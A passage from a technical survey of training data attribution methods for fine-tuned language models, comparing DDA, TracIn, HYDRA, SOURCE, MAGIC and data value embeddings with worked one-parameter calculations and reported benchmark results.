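| No subtraction of the base model's score | 15.8 | 13.4 | 67.88 |

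The subtraction made the larger difference. Without it, DDA had a higher AUC than TracIn but put fewer planted examples in the top 500. Wu and colleagues did not test DDA without the contrast, so the table doesn't show whether the subtraction would help as much in a score that lacks it. They also did not remove the subtraction and the averaging together.

The gain from averaging has more than one possible cause. Wu and colleagues argue that underfitting and overfitting distort the scores at different checkpoints, and that averaging smooths out the distortions. The model also trains on each example in every epoch, so an average over all ten checkpoints contains information about earlier updates that the fifth checkpoint lacks. Epoch 5 may also have been a poor choice. When Ladhak and colleagues varied the checkpoint used for CEA, the first was best and the worst lowered the area under the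 precision-recall curve by up to 8%. Averaging ten checkpoints saved close together around epoch 5 would reduce random variation without covering the rest of the run. If that worked as well as averaging over ten epochs, smoothing would be the better explanation.

Wu and colleagues also varied β from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, using LLaMA2 after one epoch. The AUC levelled off at a fairly low β, and precision in the top 500 and top 1,000 levelled off at a higher one. They refer to the β in Equation 9, but the formula for DDA has no β, so it is unclear whether they used the base model's gradient for the test example or the final model's. They tested only one checkpoint, so the results don't show whether the best β shrinks with training, as it does in the quadratic case.

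### Why the subtraction might help

Wu and colleagues explain the gain as the removal of a bias that the base model brings into fine-tuning. The one-parameter model from the previous sections can test this explanation, with a calculation that is original to this text. Let the correct output be the number b_1 and the hallucinated output b_2, both with the squared loss. When the parameter is θ, the contrast score of training number a_t is

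−(θ − b_1)(θ − a_t) + (θ − b_2)(θ − a_t) = (b_1 − b_2)(θ − a_t)

If b_1 is 0 and b_2 is 10, this equals 10(a_t − θ). The training numbers that pull θ most strongly towards the wrong output get the highest scores, as they should. The order is right at every checkpoint, including the base model, so there is no bias in the ranking to remove. Now average over checkpoints and subtract the base model's score:

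**(b_1 − b_2)(θ̄ − θ_0)**

where θ̄ is the mean of the saved parameters. The training number a_t drops out, as it did from the effective gradient at W = 1, so DDA gives every training example the same score.

With a single checkpoint and an adjustable β, a_t is multiplied by 1 − β. Any β below 1 preserves the correct order, β = 1 produces a tie, and any β above 1 reverses the order. In the LLaMA2 sweep, however, results improved with β at first and did not collapse at 1.5, so the LLaMA2 result must depend on something the model in this calculation lacks, such as gradients that change by different amounts for different examples. The calculation does not rule out a benefit from correcting for the initial parameters, because with many parameters the correct weight varies by direction.

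This suggests another explanation. Two cricket reports share players, places and phrases, so their gradients are probably similar even in the base model. That similarity raises one report's score for the other at every checkpoint, whether or not training on that report caused the model to write "China". The base model has not learned to call England "China" in a summary, so any similarity due to the swap should appear only during fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's score would then remove the earlier similarity and leave the new one. If this is right, DDA measures how much more similar two examples' gradients have become, and it works here because the planted facts are absent from the base model.

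Such cancellation may be especially useful because of the length of the texts. Each altered summary has one wrong word, but its gradient comes from the average loss over all its words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* scores tokens (words or pieces of words) separately and uses those scores to explain why redundant text and distractors make attribution less accurate. It improves attribution by combining only the highest token scores in each document. For XSum, scoring tokens separately might make the word "China" stand out without any subtraction.

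Contrasting correct with hallucinated outputs should already have cancelled much of the similarity between topics. Ladhak and colleagues compared two summaries of the same article that differed only in the entity, so nearly everything else cancelled. Wu and colleagues describe their correct and hallucinated outputs as separate subsets of the test data, which suggests that they came from different articles. If so, the difference between the two sets would still depend on the articles' topics, and subtracting the base model's score could remove part of that dependence. On BART, with matched pairs and a classifier, TracIn had an AUC of 99.68 without any subtraction, so better matching might have made the subtraction less important on LLaMA2 too.

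Sindlinger and colleagues found that the value of matched pairs depends on the task. For reflexive pronouns, such as "himself", and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context, influence scores did not reliably identify the relevant training sentences without the contrast. For facts and two other grammatical patterns, scores for the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking. The contrast in DDA was not ablated, and such a test could therefore have shown either that the contrast matters or that it makes little difference.

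In one published example, the test article is about a Sri Lankan cricketer, and LLaMA2's summary mentions a final Test between China and Sri Lanka. After the subtraction, DDA's five highest-ranked training summaries include a "China captain" who plays for Manchester City Women and a "China pace bowler" named Stuart Broad. Four of the five are about sport, and the other is about fog in southern England, which the altered summary calls southern China. The ranking may still partly reflect similarity in topic, but XSum summaries often mention England because of its sports teams, so altered summaries chosen at random might also be mostly about sport.

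If the subtraction mainly cancels similarities already present in the base model, it should make attribution worse when those similarities are informative. For example, a chat model might already tend to apologise, and some fine-tuning examples might strengthen that tendency. The gradients of those examples would match those of an apologetic output from the start, so DDA would subtract part of the evidence that the examples contributed to the output.

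*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) provides evidence that a base model's scores can be informative. It computed TRAK scores for GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning and measured how well each set predicted the outputs of models fine-tuned on different subsets of the data. The original GPT-2's scores had a slightly higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than the fine-tuned model's 0.1613. Training on subsets chosen with either set of scores also led to similar performance. Both LDS values are low, and TRAK differs from plain gradient similarity, but these results show that subtracting a base model's score can discard information about the effect of training examples.

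Wu and colleagues could learn more by reporting how well the base model's score alone ranks the planted examples. If the base model's score ranks them near the bottom, subtracting it would help even if it shared no bias with the later scores, and a large β would do little harm. This would fit the plateau up to β = 1.5. If the base model's ranking is no better than chance, the gain must come from variation that the base model's scores share with the later ones, and a large enough β should eventually reduce accuracy.

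### Finding planted data is not the same as predicting retraining

The XSum test measures how well a method retrieves the altered summaries. Wu and colleagues chose it because leave-one-out retraining would take too much compute for these models, and they did not retrain any of them to check the scores. The test counts every altered summary as responsible for the error, even one that had little effect because the model had already learned the swap from hundreds of others. It also counts retrieving a clean summary about China as a mistake, even if that summary made the model more likely to write "China".

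Ladhak and colleagues also removed the examples CEA identified and trained again. In a model trained on *New York Times* articles, 18.05% of summaries originally named a person who was not in the article. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by CEA reduced this to 5.24%, while removing the same number chosen by TracIn reduced it only to 17.86%. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, CEA reduced the rate of factual errors from 6.08% to 2.76%, and TracIn reduced it to 5.08%. These results show that the selected examples affected errors nobody had planted, but because the examples were removed as a large group, they do not check the size of any individual score.

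Luo and colleagues used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four language models, to look for examples that affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their responses changed the model's behaviour much more than rewriting the responses in randomly chosen examples. The selected examples were therefore relevant, but their scores didn't reliably predict the effect of changing their weight, and DDA could have the same limitation.

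To help distinguish the two explanations, one could fine-tune another copy of LLaMA2-7B-Chat on the original XSum, without the swaps, and have DDA subtract that copy's score instead of the base model's. The copy's parameters would differ from θ_0, but its gradients should contain much the same similarities between topics and no trace of the swaps. If DDA worked just as well with the copy's score, it would not depend on the run's starting parameters. If accuracy fell sharply, the explanation based on the starting parameters would look stronger.

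The opposite experiment would put the planted fact into the base model by fine-tuning LLaMA2 on some summaries that replace England with China. The resulting model would serve as θ_0 and then be trained on new summaries with the same swap. A separate run without the new swaps would show whether the new swapped summaries still make "China" more likely. If they do, a valid correction for the initial parameters should still help find them. If DDA works by cancelling old similarities, subtracting the new base model's score should remove much of the evidence needed to find them.

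Neither experiment would show whether subtraction improves the prediction of an example's effect, because testing that requires retraining. Deleting the highest-ranked altered summaries before retraining would not be enough, since any method that finds more of them would probably reduce the errors more. Sindlinger and colleagues' paired models, which share the same initial parameters, are a useful starting point. Extending this approach to DDA would mean fine-tuning many copies of a small model from the same θ_0 on random subsets of XSum, with both ordinary and altered articles. Qwen2-0.5B would be a reasonable choice, because Wu and colleagues found that DDA's accuracy differed only slightly between it and the seven-billion-parameter version.

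The LDS would then measure how well the scores predict the outputs for different values of β, including zero. The experiment should use two lengths of training, one short and one close to convergence, and compute the scores from the short run in both cases. The quadratic example suggests that a valid correction for the initial parameters should improve the LDS more for the long runs than for the short ones. If the correction doesn't improve the LDS for either length, but DDA still finds the altered summaries, the benefit is specific to retrieving planted data.

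## Following the training path: checkpoints, segments and full differentiation

The effective gradient and DDA both take a score from the end of training and correct it with a quantity computed at the base model. Another family of methods estimates the unrolled response itself by going back over the training run. These methods need no correction for the starting parameters, because a calculation that begins at θ_0 already includes their effect. However, they require a lot of compute, because the response has a term for every training step, and each term contains a product of Hessians from all the later steps.

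The sum is easier to handle backwards. Let v_T be the gradient of the output f at the final parameters, and for each earlier step set

v_k = (I − ηH_k) v_(k+1)

The influence score is then

score = −η Σ v_(k+1) · g_k, with k running from 0 to T − 1

where g_k is the training example's gradient at step k, as before. The vector v_(k+1) gives the change in the final output that would follow from a small change in the parameters just after step k. Each step therefore contributes the push that the example gave, weighted by how much of that push still matters at the end. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of v and in how much of the run they store.

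### TracIn adds up changes in the test loss

Garima and colleagues derived TracIn from an idealised run that uses one training example per step, not as an approximation to this sum. They define an example's influence as the total fall in test loss over the steps that used it. Over all training examples, these influences sum to the test loss at θ_0 minus the test loss at θ_T. For the XSum summariser's wrong word "China", TracIn would divide the whole difference between the base model's loss and the fine-tuned model's loss among the training articles.

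When the steps are small, the fall in test loss at one step is close to η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Garima and colleagues checked this on a small digit classifier, where the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Saving the parameters at every step takes too much space, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints θ_i:

TracIn = Σ η_i ∇f(z_e, θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_i)

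Positive TracIn scores mark helpful examples, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the scores above. TracIn includes the training example's updates at the saved checkpoints, but it uses the test gradient at each checkpoint, ∇f(z_e, θ_k), in place of v_(k+1). It therefore ignores how later training steps change the effect of an earlier update.

This can reverse the sign of a score, as the one-parameter example shows. (This section's calculations with that example are also original to this text.) The run starts at 5 and ends at 1.74 after ten steps, and the training example is the number 1. Suppose the test example is the number 3, with loss ½(θ − 3)². Training on the 1 lowers the test loss while θ is above 3 and raises it once θ has passed 3. The early decreases are larger, so TracIn over all ten steps is −1.53, with its sign flipped so that a negative score marks the 1 as helpful.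 But if the run were repeated with extra weight on the 1, θ would end further below 3 and the test loss would be higher, so the exact score is positive, at +1.62.

Garima and colleagues would not count this as an error. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that TracIn tracks the parameters over time with a fixed training set, while most other definitions of influence are based on what would happen with a different training set. Garima and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that if the training data contain two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the two together had a large effect. TracIn assigns influence to both. This helps when searching for altered XSum summaries, since hundreds of them train the model to make the same swap, but not when predicting the result of retraining.

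Scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. In the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint, because late in training the loss is flat and the gradients are small. On a set of small photographs, the checkpoint from epoch 30 was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 was better for finding mislabelled trucks. A score from the final checkpoint alone misses what the model learned from an example early on. TracIn adds the gradient products from early and late checkpoints alike, whereas DDA subtracts the product at the base model.

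### Differentiating through every step, with and without the Hessian

Hara and colleagues compute the backward recursion almost as written above. Their method, SGD-Influence, saves the parameters, the step size and the list of examples in the batch at every training step. It then goes through the saved steps in reverse, adding each example's contribution to its score and updating v. The update needs only the product of the Hessian with v, not the full Hessian. For plain gradient descent, the method keeps every term of the unrolled response, and the remaining error comes from using a derivative to approximate the effect of deleting an example.

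Storage is the obstacle to differentiating through all of training. A model of seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ten epochs on XSum in batches of 64 would take about 31,900 steps, so saving the parameters at every step would require roughly 450 terabytes. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters by 2024. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered going back through only the last epoch. This treats the parameters at the start of that epoch as given, so it leaves out any effect an example had earlier in training.

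HYDRA makes the calculation cheaper by dropping the curvature. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, follow the whole run but set every Hessian to zero, so v stays equal to the test gradient at the final parameters. The score becomes

−η Σ ∇f(z_e, θ_T) · g_k

This still requires the parameters from every step where the example appeared. Unlike TracIn, it uses the final test gradient throughout, so for the number 3 in the last example it gives +2.84, which has the right sign but is too large.

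When the Hessian is set to zero, the effect an example has on the parameters at each step never fades. In the one-parameter run, HYDRA estimates the response as −1.79 after 30 steps, when the exact value is +0.25. After 100 steps the estimate is +5.0 and still rising by 0.1 per step, while the exact response has settled at +1. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that removing the Hessian causes only a bounded error under moderate conditions, but a bounded error can still be large.

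If the example's gradient is constant, HYDRA multiplies it by ηT in every direction, regardless of curvature. For 50 steps of size 0.1, this factor is 5. The correct factor is 4.88 in a direction with curvature 0.01 but 0.99 in one with curvature 1. HYDRA is therefore accurate in directions where training has barely begun to converge, but exaggerates the influence in directions with high curvature. It may work reasonably well for a very short fine-tuning run with small steps.

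### SOURCE divides the run into segments

SOURCE, a method proposed by Bae, Lin and colleagues, keeps the curvature but does not follow every step. It divides the run into a few segments and, within each one, replaces the example's gradient, the Hessian and the step size with their averages ḡ, H and η. The long product and the long sum then both have short formulas.

Take a segment of K steps. A change that was present at its start is multiplied by I − ηH at every step, so at its end the change has been multiplied by

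(I − ηH)^K ≈ **exp(−ηKH)**

The exponential of a matrix acts on each direction separately. In a direction with curvature σ it multiplies the change by exp(−ηKσ).

The example also gives new pushes during the segment. Each one has size ηḡ and shrinks over the steps that remain, so together they come to a geometric series:

η [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)^(K−1)] ḡ = [I − (I − ηH)^K] H⁻¹ ḡ

With the same exponential approximation, the factor on ḡ in a direction with curvature σ is

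**F(σ) = (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ**

With two segments, the response is −[F_2 ḡ_2 + exp(−ηK_2 H_2) F_1 ḡ_1]. The exponential factor carries the first segment's contribution through the second segment to the final parameters. Each further segment adds a similar term.

In steep directions F is close to 1/σ, as in the classical influence function. In flat ones it is close to ηK, because the example has had only K steps to affect the parameters. The expression 1/(σ + λ) has the same two limits if λ = 1/(ηK), and between them it is lower than F by at most about 23%. A single segment is therefore much like an influence function with damping set by the length of training instead of by trial and error. However, SOURCE averages the gradient and the Hessian over the segment, while an influence function takes them from the final checkpoint.

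One segment is not enough to account for the starting parameters correctly. If the gradient comes only from the final checkpoint, θ_0 affects the score only through θ_T. If the gradient is averaged over the run, early gradients also affect the score, but they get the same weight as late ones, even in steep directions where later training has erased their effect. The table compares the methods on the one-parameter run from θ_0 = 5, with f equal to θ. SOURCE's averages in the table cover all the steps in a segment.

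| Estimate of the response to the number 1 | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function at θ_T | −0.74 | +0.79 | +0.97 |
| HYDRA | −2.26 | −1.79 | +0.03 |
| SOURCE, one segment | −1.43 | −0.57 | +0.01 |
| SOURCE, five segments | −1.26 | +0.20 | +0.82 |
| Exact response | −1.29 | +0.25 | +0.85 |

After 50 steps, using a single segment does far worse than the plain influence function. The average gradient is almost zero because a few large gradients near θ = 5 cancel many small ones near 0. Using five segments fixes this because a change made in the first segment then shrinks to exp(−4), or about 2%, of its size by the end. The starting point in this example is unusually far from the data, so a fine-tuning run would probably show a weaker effect.

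For SOURCE, Bae, Lin and colleagues use six checkpoints in three segments and approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC. SOURCE takes about six times as long as influence functions because it repeats the same work at each checkpoint. A faster variant, which averages the parameters within each segment, takes about three times as long as influence functions. SOURCE does not require a record of the steps at which an example appeared, because it estimates the average effect over random batch orders from a fixed θ_0. The formulas also extend to optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, and to runs with two stages on different data.

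### SOURCE on models trained for three epochs

Bae, Lin and colleagues first tested models trained close to convergence. For a small network trained for 20 epochs on images of clothing (FashionMNIST), the linear datamodeling score was 0.46 for SOURCE, 0.30 for influence functions, 0.20 for TracIn and 0.16 for HYDRA. HYDRA scored below TracIn even though it had access to every step rather than six checkpoints, so storing more of the run did not help without curvature information. Chen, Li and colleagues had reported that HYDRA beat influence functions, perhaps because their comparison used a weaker approximation to the Hessian.

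The tests on unconverged models used two datasets. One was FashionMNIST again, with random labels on 30% of the images. The other was Concrete, where a network predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients, with 30% of the target values replaced by random numbers. Both networks trained for only three epochs, which keeps a network from memorising the wrong labels, and a checkpoint was saved after each epoch. On both tasks TracIn beat influence functions, reversing the earlier order, and SOURCE beat them both. SOURCE applied to a single model usually did better than the other methods averaged over ten models.

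This is the most direct evidence that modelling the run helps when training stops early, but the experiment changed both the labels and the training time. A further test on linear models separates the two effects. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained a linear regression on the Concrete data and a logistic regression on data about diabetes, again for three epochs. SOURCE, with only one segment, beat influence functions at every subset size they tried, and its lead shrank as they trained for longer. When they trained the same models to the minimum, influence functions predicted the results of retraining very well. These losses have a single minimum and no labels were altered, so early stopping must account for SOURCE's lead.

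It is less clear which effect of early stopping SOURCE corrects. Bae, Lin and colleagues gave influence functions a damping constant of only 10⁻⁸, whereas SOURCE has damping built in. The three-epoch FashionMNIST run had about 280 steps with an effective step size of 0.1, so a single segment implies damping of about 0.035, more than three million times as large. Undamped influence functions greatly overestimate the response in flat directions after a short run, so much of SOURCE's lead could come from this difference alone. SOURCE's damping depends on the length of the run but not on θ_0.

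An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK) would be the natural control. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used the damping implied by SOURCE when they returned to the three-epoch FashionMNIST task, but they were testing a more accurate way to multiply by the inverse Hessian. Their method starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it over a few hundred iterations. It raised the linear datamodeling score in almost all their settings, for both influence functions and SOURCE. They conclude that influence functions can predict retraining well even where the assumptions of the derivation fail, as long as the inverse-Hessian product is accurate. An accurate product still cannot recover an example's effect from a stage of training that the final gradient no longer reflects, so it complements SOURCE.

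### MAGIC differentiates the whole run exactly

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids all of these approximations. Each of its scores is the exact unrolled response of a particular training run, which is the derivative of the final output with respect to a training example's weight, computed through every step the optimiser took. For a model trained with Adam, the computation also tracks changes in the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, since an extra example affects those too.

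The calculation uses the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Going backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order. REPLAY saves only some of these states and recovers the others by running training forward again from the nearest saved one. For T steps, it needs about T + T log T training steps in total, while the number of states it holds grows only with log T. For the 31,900 steps of the XSum example, it holds on the order of fifteen states instead of 31,900.

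Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the resulting losses with MAGIC's predictions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on small photographs, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, while those from the earlier methods had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removed share grew towards 20%, because the derivative describes only the effect of small changes in the weights.

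These scores are not comparable with SOURCE's 0.46. Bae, Lin and colleagues removed half the data and averaged the retrained models over several random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice the same in each retraining. They call this single-model attribution because the goal is to predict how this particular model would have turned out with other data. Fixing the run removes the noise that limits other tests. It also puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, since they are designed to predict the average over many runs and cannot account for what is peculiar to one. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would also predict that average, but would take more computation.

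The scores' dependence on one run is an advantage when accounting for the starting parameters, because the scores reflect the θ_0 that the run used. Two runs that reach the same θ_T from different base models can correctly have different scores. In fine-tuning, θ_0 is usually a published base model that every retraining would share anyway.

MAGIC requires a separate replay for every output it explains, and each replay takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a single output, MAGIC can still be faster than the two earlier methods. On the photographs it took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while they took 20 to 100 times as long, because most of their work is preparation that can be reused for any number of outputs. Explaining the 50 hallucinated XSum summaries one by one with MAGIC would take 150 to 250 times as much computation as the original fine-tuning.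 Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues add that differentiating through training does not yet have the kind of specialised software that speeds up ordinary training.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. If the output changes erratically as an example's weight varies, even an exact derivative at one point is useless for prediction. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues find smooth versions of common recipes, but this can take some work. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point θ_0, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

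### Explaining many outputs with fewer replays

Differentiation is linear, so one replay can handle a weighted sum of outputs. For example, a single replay of the summed loss on all 50 hallucinations gives exactly the sum of their 50 sets of scores, which can be used to find the training summaries behind them as a group. Separate scores for each output are harder to get. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to recover them from a small number of weighted sums.

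The scores form a table with one row per output and one column per training example. Each replay computes one weighted combination of the rows. If the rows are similar, a few combinations capture most of their content, and one can estimate each row as the closest mixture of the combinations already computed. Finding these mixtures requires one extra pass forward through training after each replay, and that pass covers all the outputs at once.

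MAGE and SPELL are two proposed ways to choose the combinations. MAGE follows the directions in which the outputs' gradients at the final parameters are largest, which keeps the total squared error of the table small. SPELL divides each output by the estimated size of its scores, so that outputs with small scores count as much as outputs with large ones. This suits the linear datamodeling score, which weights every output equally.

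They pretrained a language model with 92 million parameters on short children's stories and then fine-tuned it on another 2,048 passages for 256 steps, starting every run from the same pretrained checkpoint. The outputs were the losses on single words in 500 unseen passages. The table gives the linear datamodeling score with 1% of the fine-tuning data removed.

| Replays | SPELL | Random combinations | MAGE | One output per replay |
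| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

MAGIC, which runs all 500 replays, scored 0.995, so a fifth of the computation gave a little over half of the accuracy. On ResNet-9, SPELL scored 0.34 with 50 replays and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC. SPELL is useful for surveying many outputs, but running 50 separate replays is still better when there are only 50 outputs to explain. In the last column, the outputs with their own replay have nearly perfect scores, and the average is low because the other 450 score poorly.

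The size of the scores varied greatly between outputs, by more than seven orders of magnitude in the language model. With 300 replays for 600 outputs, MAGE had a linear datamodeling score of 1.00 on the quarter of outputs with the largest scores and 0.43 on the quarter with the smallest, while SPELL had 0.86 and 0.69. The length of an output's gradient at θ_T had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the size of its scores, so a user can tell before the first replay which outputs MAGE would be least accurate on.

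For early-stopped fine-tuning, the 0.995 matters more than the savings, because it shows that the exact response from a fixed base model can predict retraining almost perfectly after only two epochs, when the model is still far from a minimum. But this is an easy case for a derivative, because the model cannot move far in 256 steps at a very low learning rate. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues compared different ways of estimating the same table and did not include TracIn, HYDRA or influence functions. A method that needs less compute might have done almost as well in such a short run.

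### Scoring an example by when it was used

All the scores so far are for an example as a whole, but an example's effect also depends on when it is used in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each use separately. Each score measures how the final loss would change if the example were left out of one training step and everything else in the run stayed the same. Two identical passages can then have different scores, which is impossible with an influence function computed at θ_T.

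Their method reverses the order of the calculation. MAGIC carries the test gradient back through the run, which is why each new output needs a new replay. Wang, Song and colleagues carry the training gradient forward instead and save the result,

e_k = η (I − ηH_(T−1)) … (I − ηH_(k+1)) g_k

which they call a data value embedding. It contains nothing about the test example. To score a new output, one takes the dot product of e_k with the output's gradient at θ_T, apart from the sign, and this is almost instantaneous.

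To reduce the computation, the method replaces each Hessian with a sum built from the gradients of the examples in that step's batch. Multiplying by I − ηH then subtracts from the vector a share of each later example's gradient, in proportion to how similar the two gradients are. An early XSum report about cricket would lose influence with every later report about cricket, because the model learns much the same thing from the later ones. The replacement also makes it possible to work backwards from the last step and reuse existing embeddings. The gradients are saved during training and compressed by random projection to about a thousand numbers each. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of its usual dataset, the embeddings took 171 gigabytes. The method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for a fast implementation of influence functions.

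On a small digit classifier trained for three epochs, the scores had a high rank correlation with the true effect of leaving out an example, whether it was left out of only the last epoch or all three. The correlation was very weak for influence functions. The run was again fixed, with the same batch order in each retraining.

In Pythia, a batch's average score depended strongly on its position in the run. Scores were very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose steadily towards the end. The one-parameter example would lead us to expect the final rise, since fewer steps remain to erase a late push, but not the early peak, since later steps in that example erase nearly all of the first push. Wang, Song and colleagues explain the peak by the large gradients at the beginning of training, which shrink so quickly that later updates undo little of the early ones.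 This fits Belrose and Scherlis's finding that many directions in parameter space preserve or magnify early changes. A fine-tuning run may have no such peak, because it starts from a model that is already past the steepest part of training.

These phases come from estimated scores, but a separate experiment supports them. Wang, Song and colleagues trained Pythia with a procedure that picks helpful examples for each batch. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as using it throughout, and reduced the selection overhead more than fivefold. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the full benefit.

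They also followed a passage about a military video game that was both in a GPT-2 model's training data and used as the test example. As expected, the passage was its own most influential training example after the second and third epochs. After the first epoch, however, a passage about the history of war scored higher, because the model had trained on the video-game passage during the stretch of low influence and on similar text since. Anyone using the first-epoch scores to find the source of the model's knowledge would have ranked a related passage above the exact copy.

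The formula for e_k assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam or AdamW. Wang, Song and colleagues acknowledge this and report that using the formula anyway worked well in their experiments. However, in a comparison by Deng and colleagues on GPT-2, the gradient descent formula predicted retraining much less accurately than the real AdamW updates did, which suggests more caution. SOURCE accounts for the optimiser approximately, and MAGIC does so exactly.

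## When the starting parameters were themselves learned from data

Fine-tuning starts from a base model's parameters, θ_0, which were learned from a very large collection of documents during pretraining. Part of θ_0's effect on the fine-tuned model's behaviour can therefore be attributed to those documents instead of being subtracted as a bias. The attribution is only partial because θ_0 also depends on the random parameters pretraining started from and on the order of the pretraining data.

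Suppose the XSum summariser writes that Cardiff is the capital of Wales. This fact appeared in an encyclopedia article in the pretraining data and again in a news article in the fine-tuning data. Someone who asks where the statement came from may want to know the contribution of either article, and the two questions need different experiments. We can measure what the news article added, given this base model, by fine-tuning again from the same θ_0 without that article. To measure what the encyclopedia article contributed through the base model, we have to pretrain again without it, which gives a different θ_0, and then fine-tune on the unchanged XSum data.

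Removing either article alone may change nothing, even if removing both would change the model's answer, as can happen with duplicate training examples. The two answers therefore can't be treated as shares of a total.

For the encyclopedia article, the chain rule gives the response of the final parameters:

dθ_T/dε = (I − ηH_(T−1)) … (I − ηH_0) · dθ_0/dε

The last factor is the article's effect on the base model. The product before it is the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, and it determines how much of that effect remains after fine-tuning.

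### Why one influence function over the pooled data fails

Computing ordinary influence scores at θ_T with the pretraining and fine-tuning data combined into one training set assumes that θ_T is optimal for both datasets together. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that θ_T may no longer be optimal for the first dataset, because later training can overwrite what the model learned from earlier data (catastrophic forgetting).

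The one-parameter example shows the size of the error. (These calculations are again original to this text.) Suppose the pretraining data average 5 and pretraining reaches its minimum, so θ_0 = 5. The fine-tuning data average 0, as before, and the number 1 appears in both datasets. Its influence on θ_0 is 1 − 5 = −4, and each fine-tuning step multiplies this influence by 0.9.

| Fine-tuning steps | Response to the pretraining copy | Response to the fine-tuning copy | Pooled score for either copy |
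| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −1.39 | −1.29 | −0.74 |
| 30 | −0.17 | +0.25 | +0.79 |
| 50 | −0.02 | +0.85 | +0.97 |

After 50 steps, the pretraining copy has only a very small negative effect. The pooled formula still gives it the same large positive score as the fine-tuning copy, because both copies have the same gradient at θ_T.

Wang, Song and colleagues point out that the fading of the pretraining copy's effect differs from forgetting, because later examples reduce that effect most when they are similar to the copy. If XSum contained many articles about Cardiff, the summariser would be more likely to get the fact right, but the encyclopedia article would have less effect.

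### SOURCE with two stages

SOURCE can separate the stages because it already divides a run into segments. Make pretraining the first segment and fine-tuning the second. A pretraining document gives pushes only in the first segment, so its response has a single term. For a change in weight equal to the document's ordinary share of the average loss, 1/N_1, the final parameters change by

**−(1/N_1) S_2 r_1**

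Here N_1 is the number of pretraining documents and r_1 = F_1 ḡ_1 is the first segment's response, with the sign taken out. The matrix S_2 = exp(−η_2 K_2 H_2) gives the part of that response that remains after K_2 steps of fine-tuning. The Hessian H_2 is computed from the fine-tuning data alone. In the example, S_2 is 0.37 after ten steps, so the estimated response is −1.47, compared with an exact value of −1.39.

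When a model has many parameters, the document's effect remains mainly in directions that the fine-tuning data barely constrain. Fine-tuning on news summaries may therefore preserve most of a chemistry document's influence on chemistry questions.

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested the formula on two image tasks. For RotatedMNIST, they trained a small network for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. For PACS, they trained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 epochs on art paintings. In both cases, the test images came from the second dataset, and the task was to attribute the final model's behaviour to images from the first. They pooled the two datasets for influence functions and TRAK, which cannot separate training stages.

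SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score on both tasks, and it usually scored higher using one model than the other methods did when averaged over ten models. Another experiment on RotatedMNIST used 100 correctly classified test images. For each one, it removed the first-stage images that each method ranked highest and repeated the training. Removing the images ranked highest by SOURCE caused misclassification more often than removing those ranked highest by the other methods, by a wider margin than on most single-stage tasks.

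These results show that a two-stage formula can predict the effect of first-stage data better than pooling does. They don't show how much of the gain comes from S_2, since SOURCE also differs from influence functions in its damping and its use of several checkpoints. The two stages were also closely related, with the same classes of object in a different orientation or style. In PACS, ResNet-50 had been pretrained on other images before the first stage, and the experiment treats that pretraining as fixed. The user has to choose how far back to assign credit.

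Someone who downloads a base model may not have the pretraining checkpoints and details, such as the learning rates, that SOURCE needs. Bae, Lin and colleagues also warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pretrained, so averaging them over one long segment could be inaccurate. More segments would help, but each adds computation.

### The multi-stage influence function

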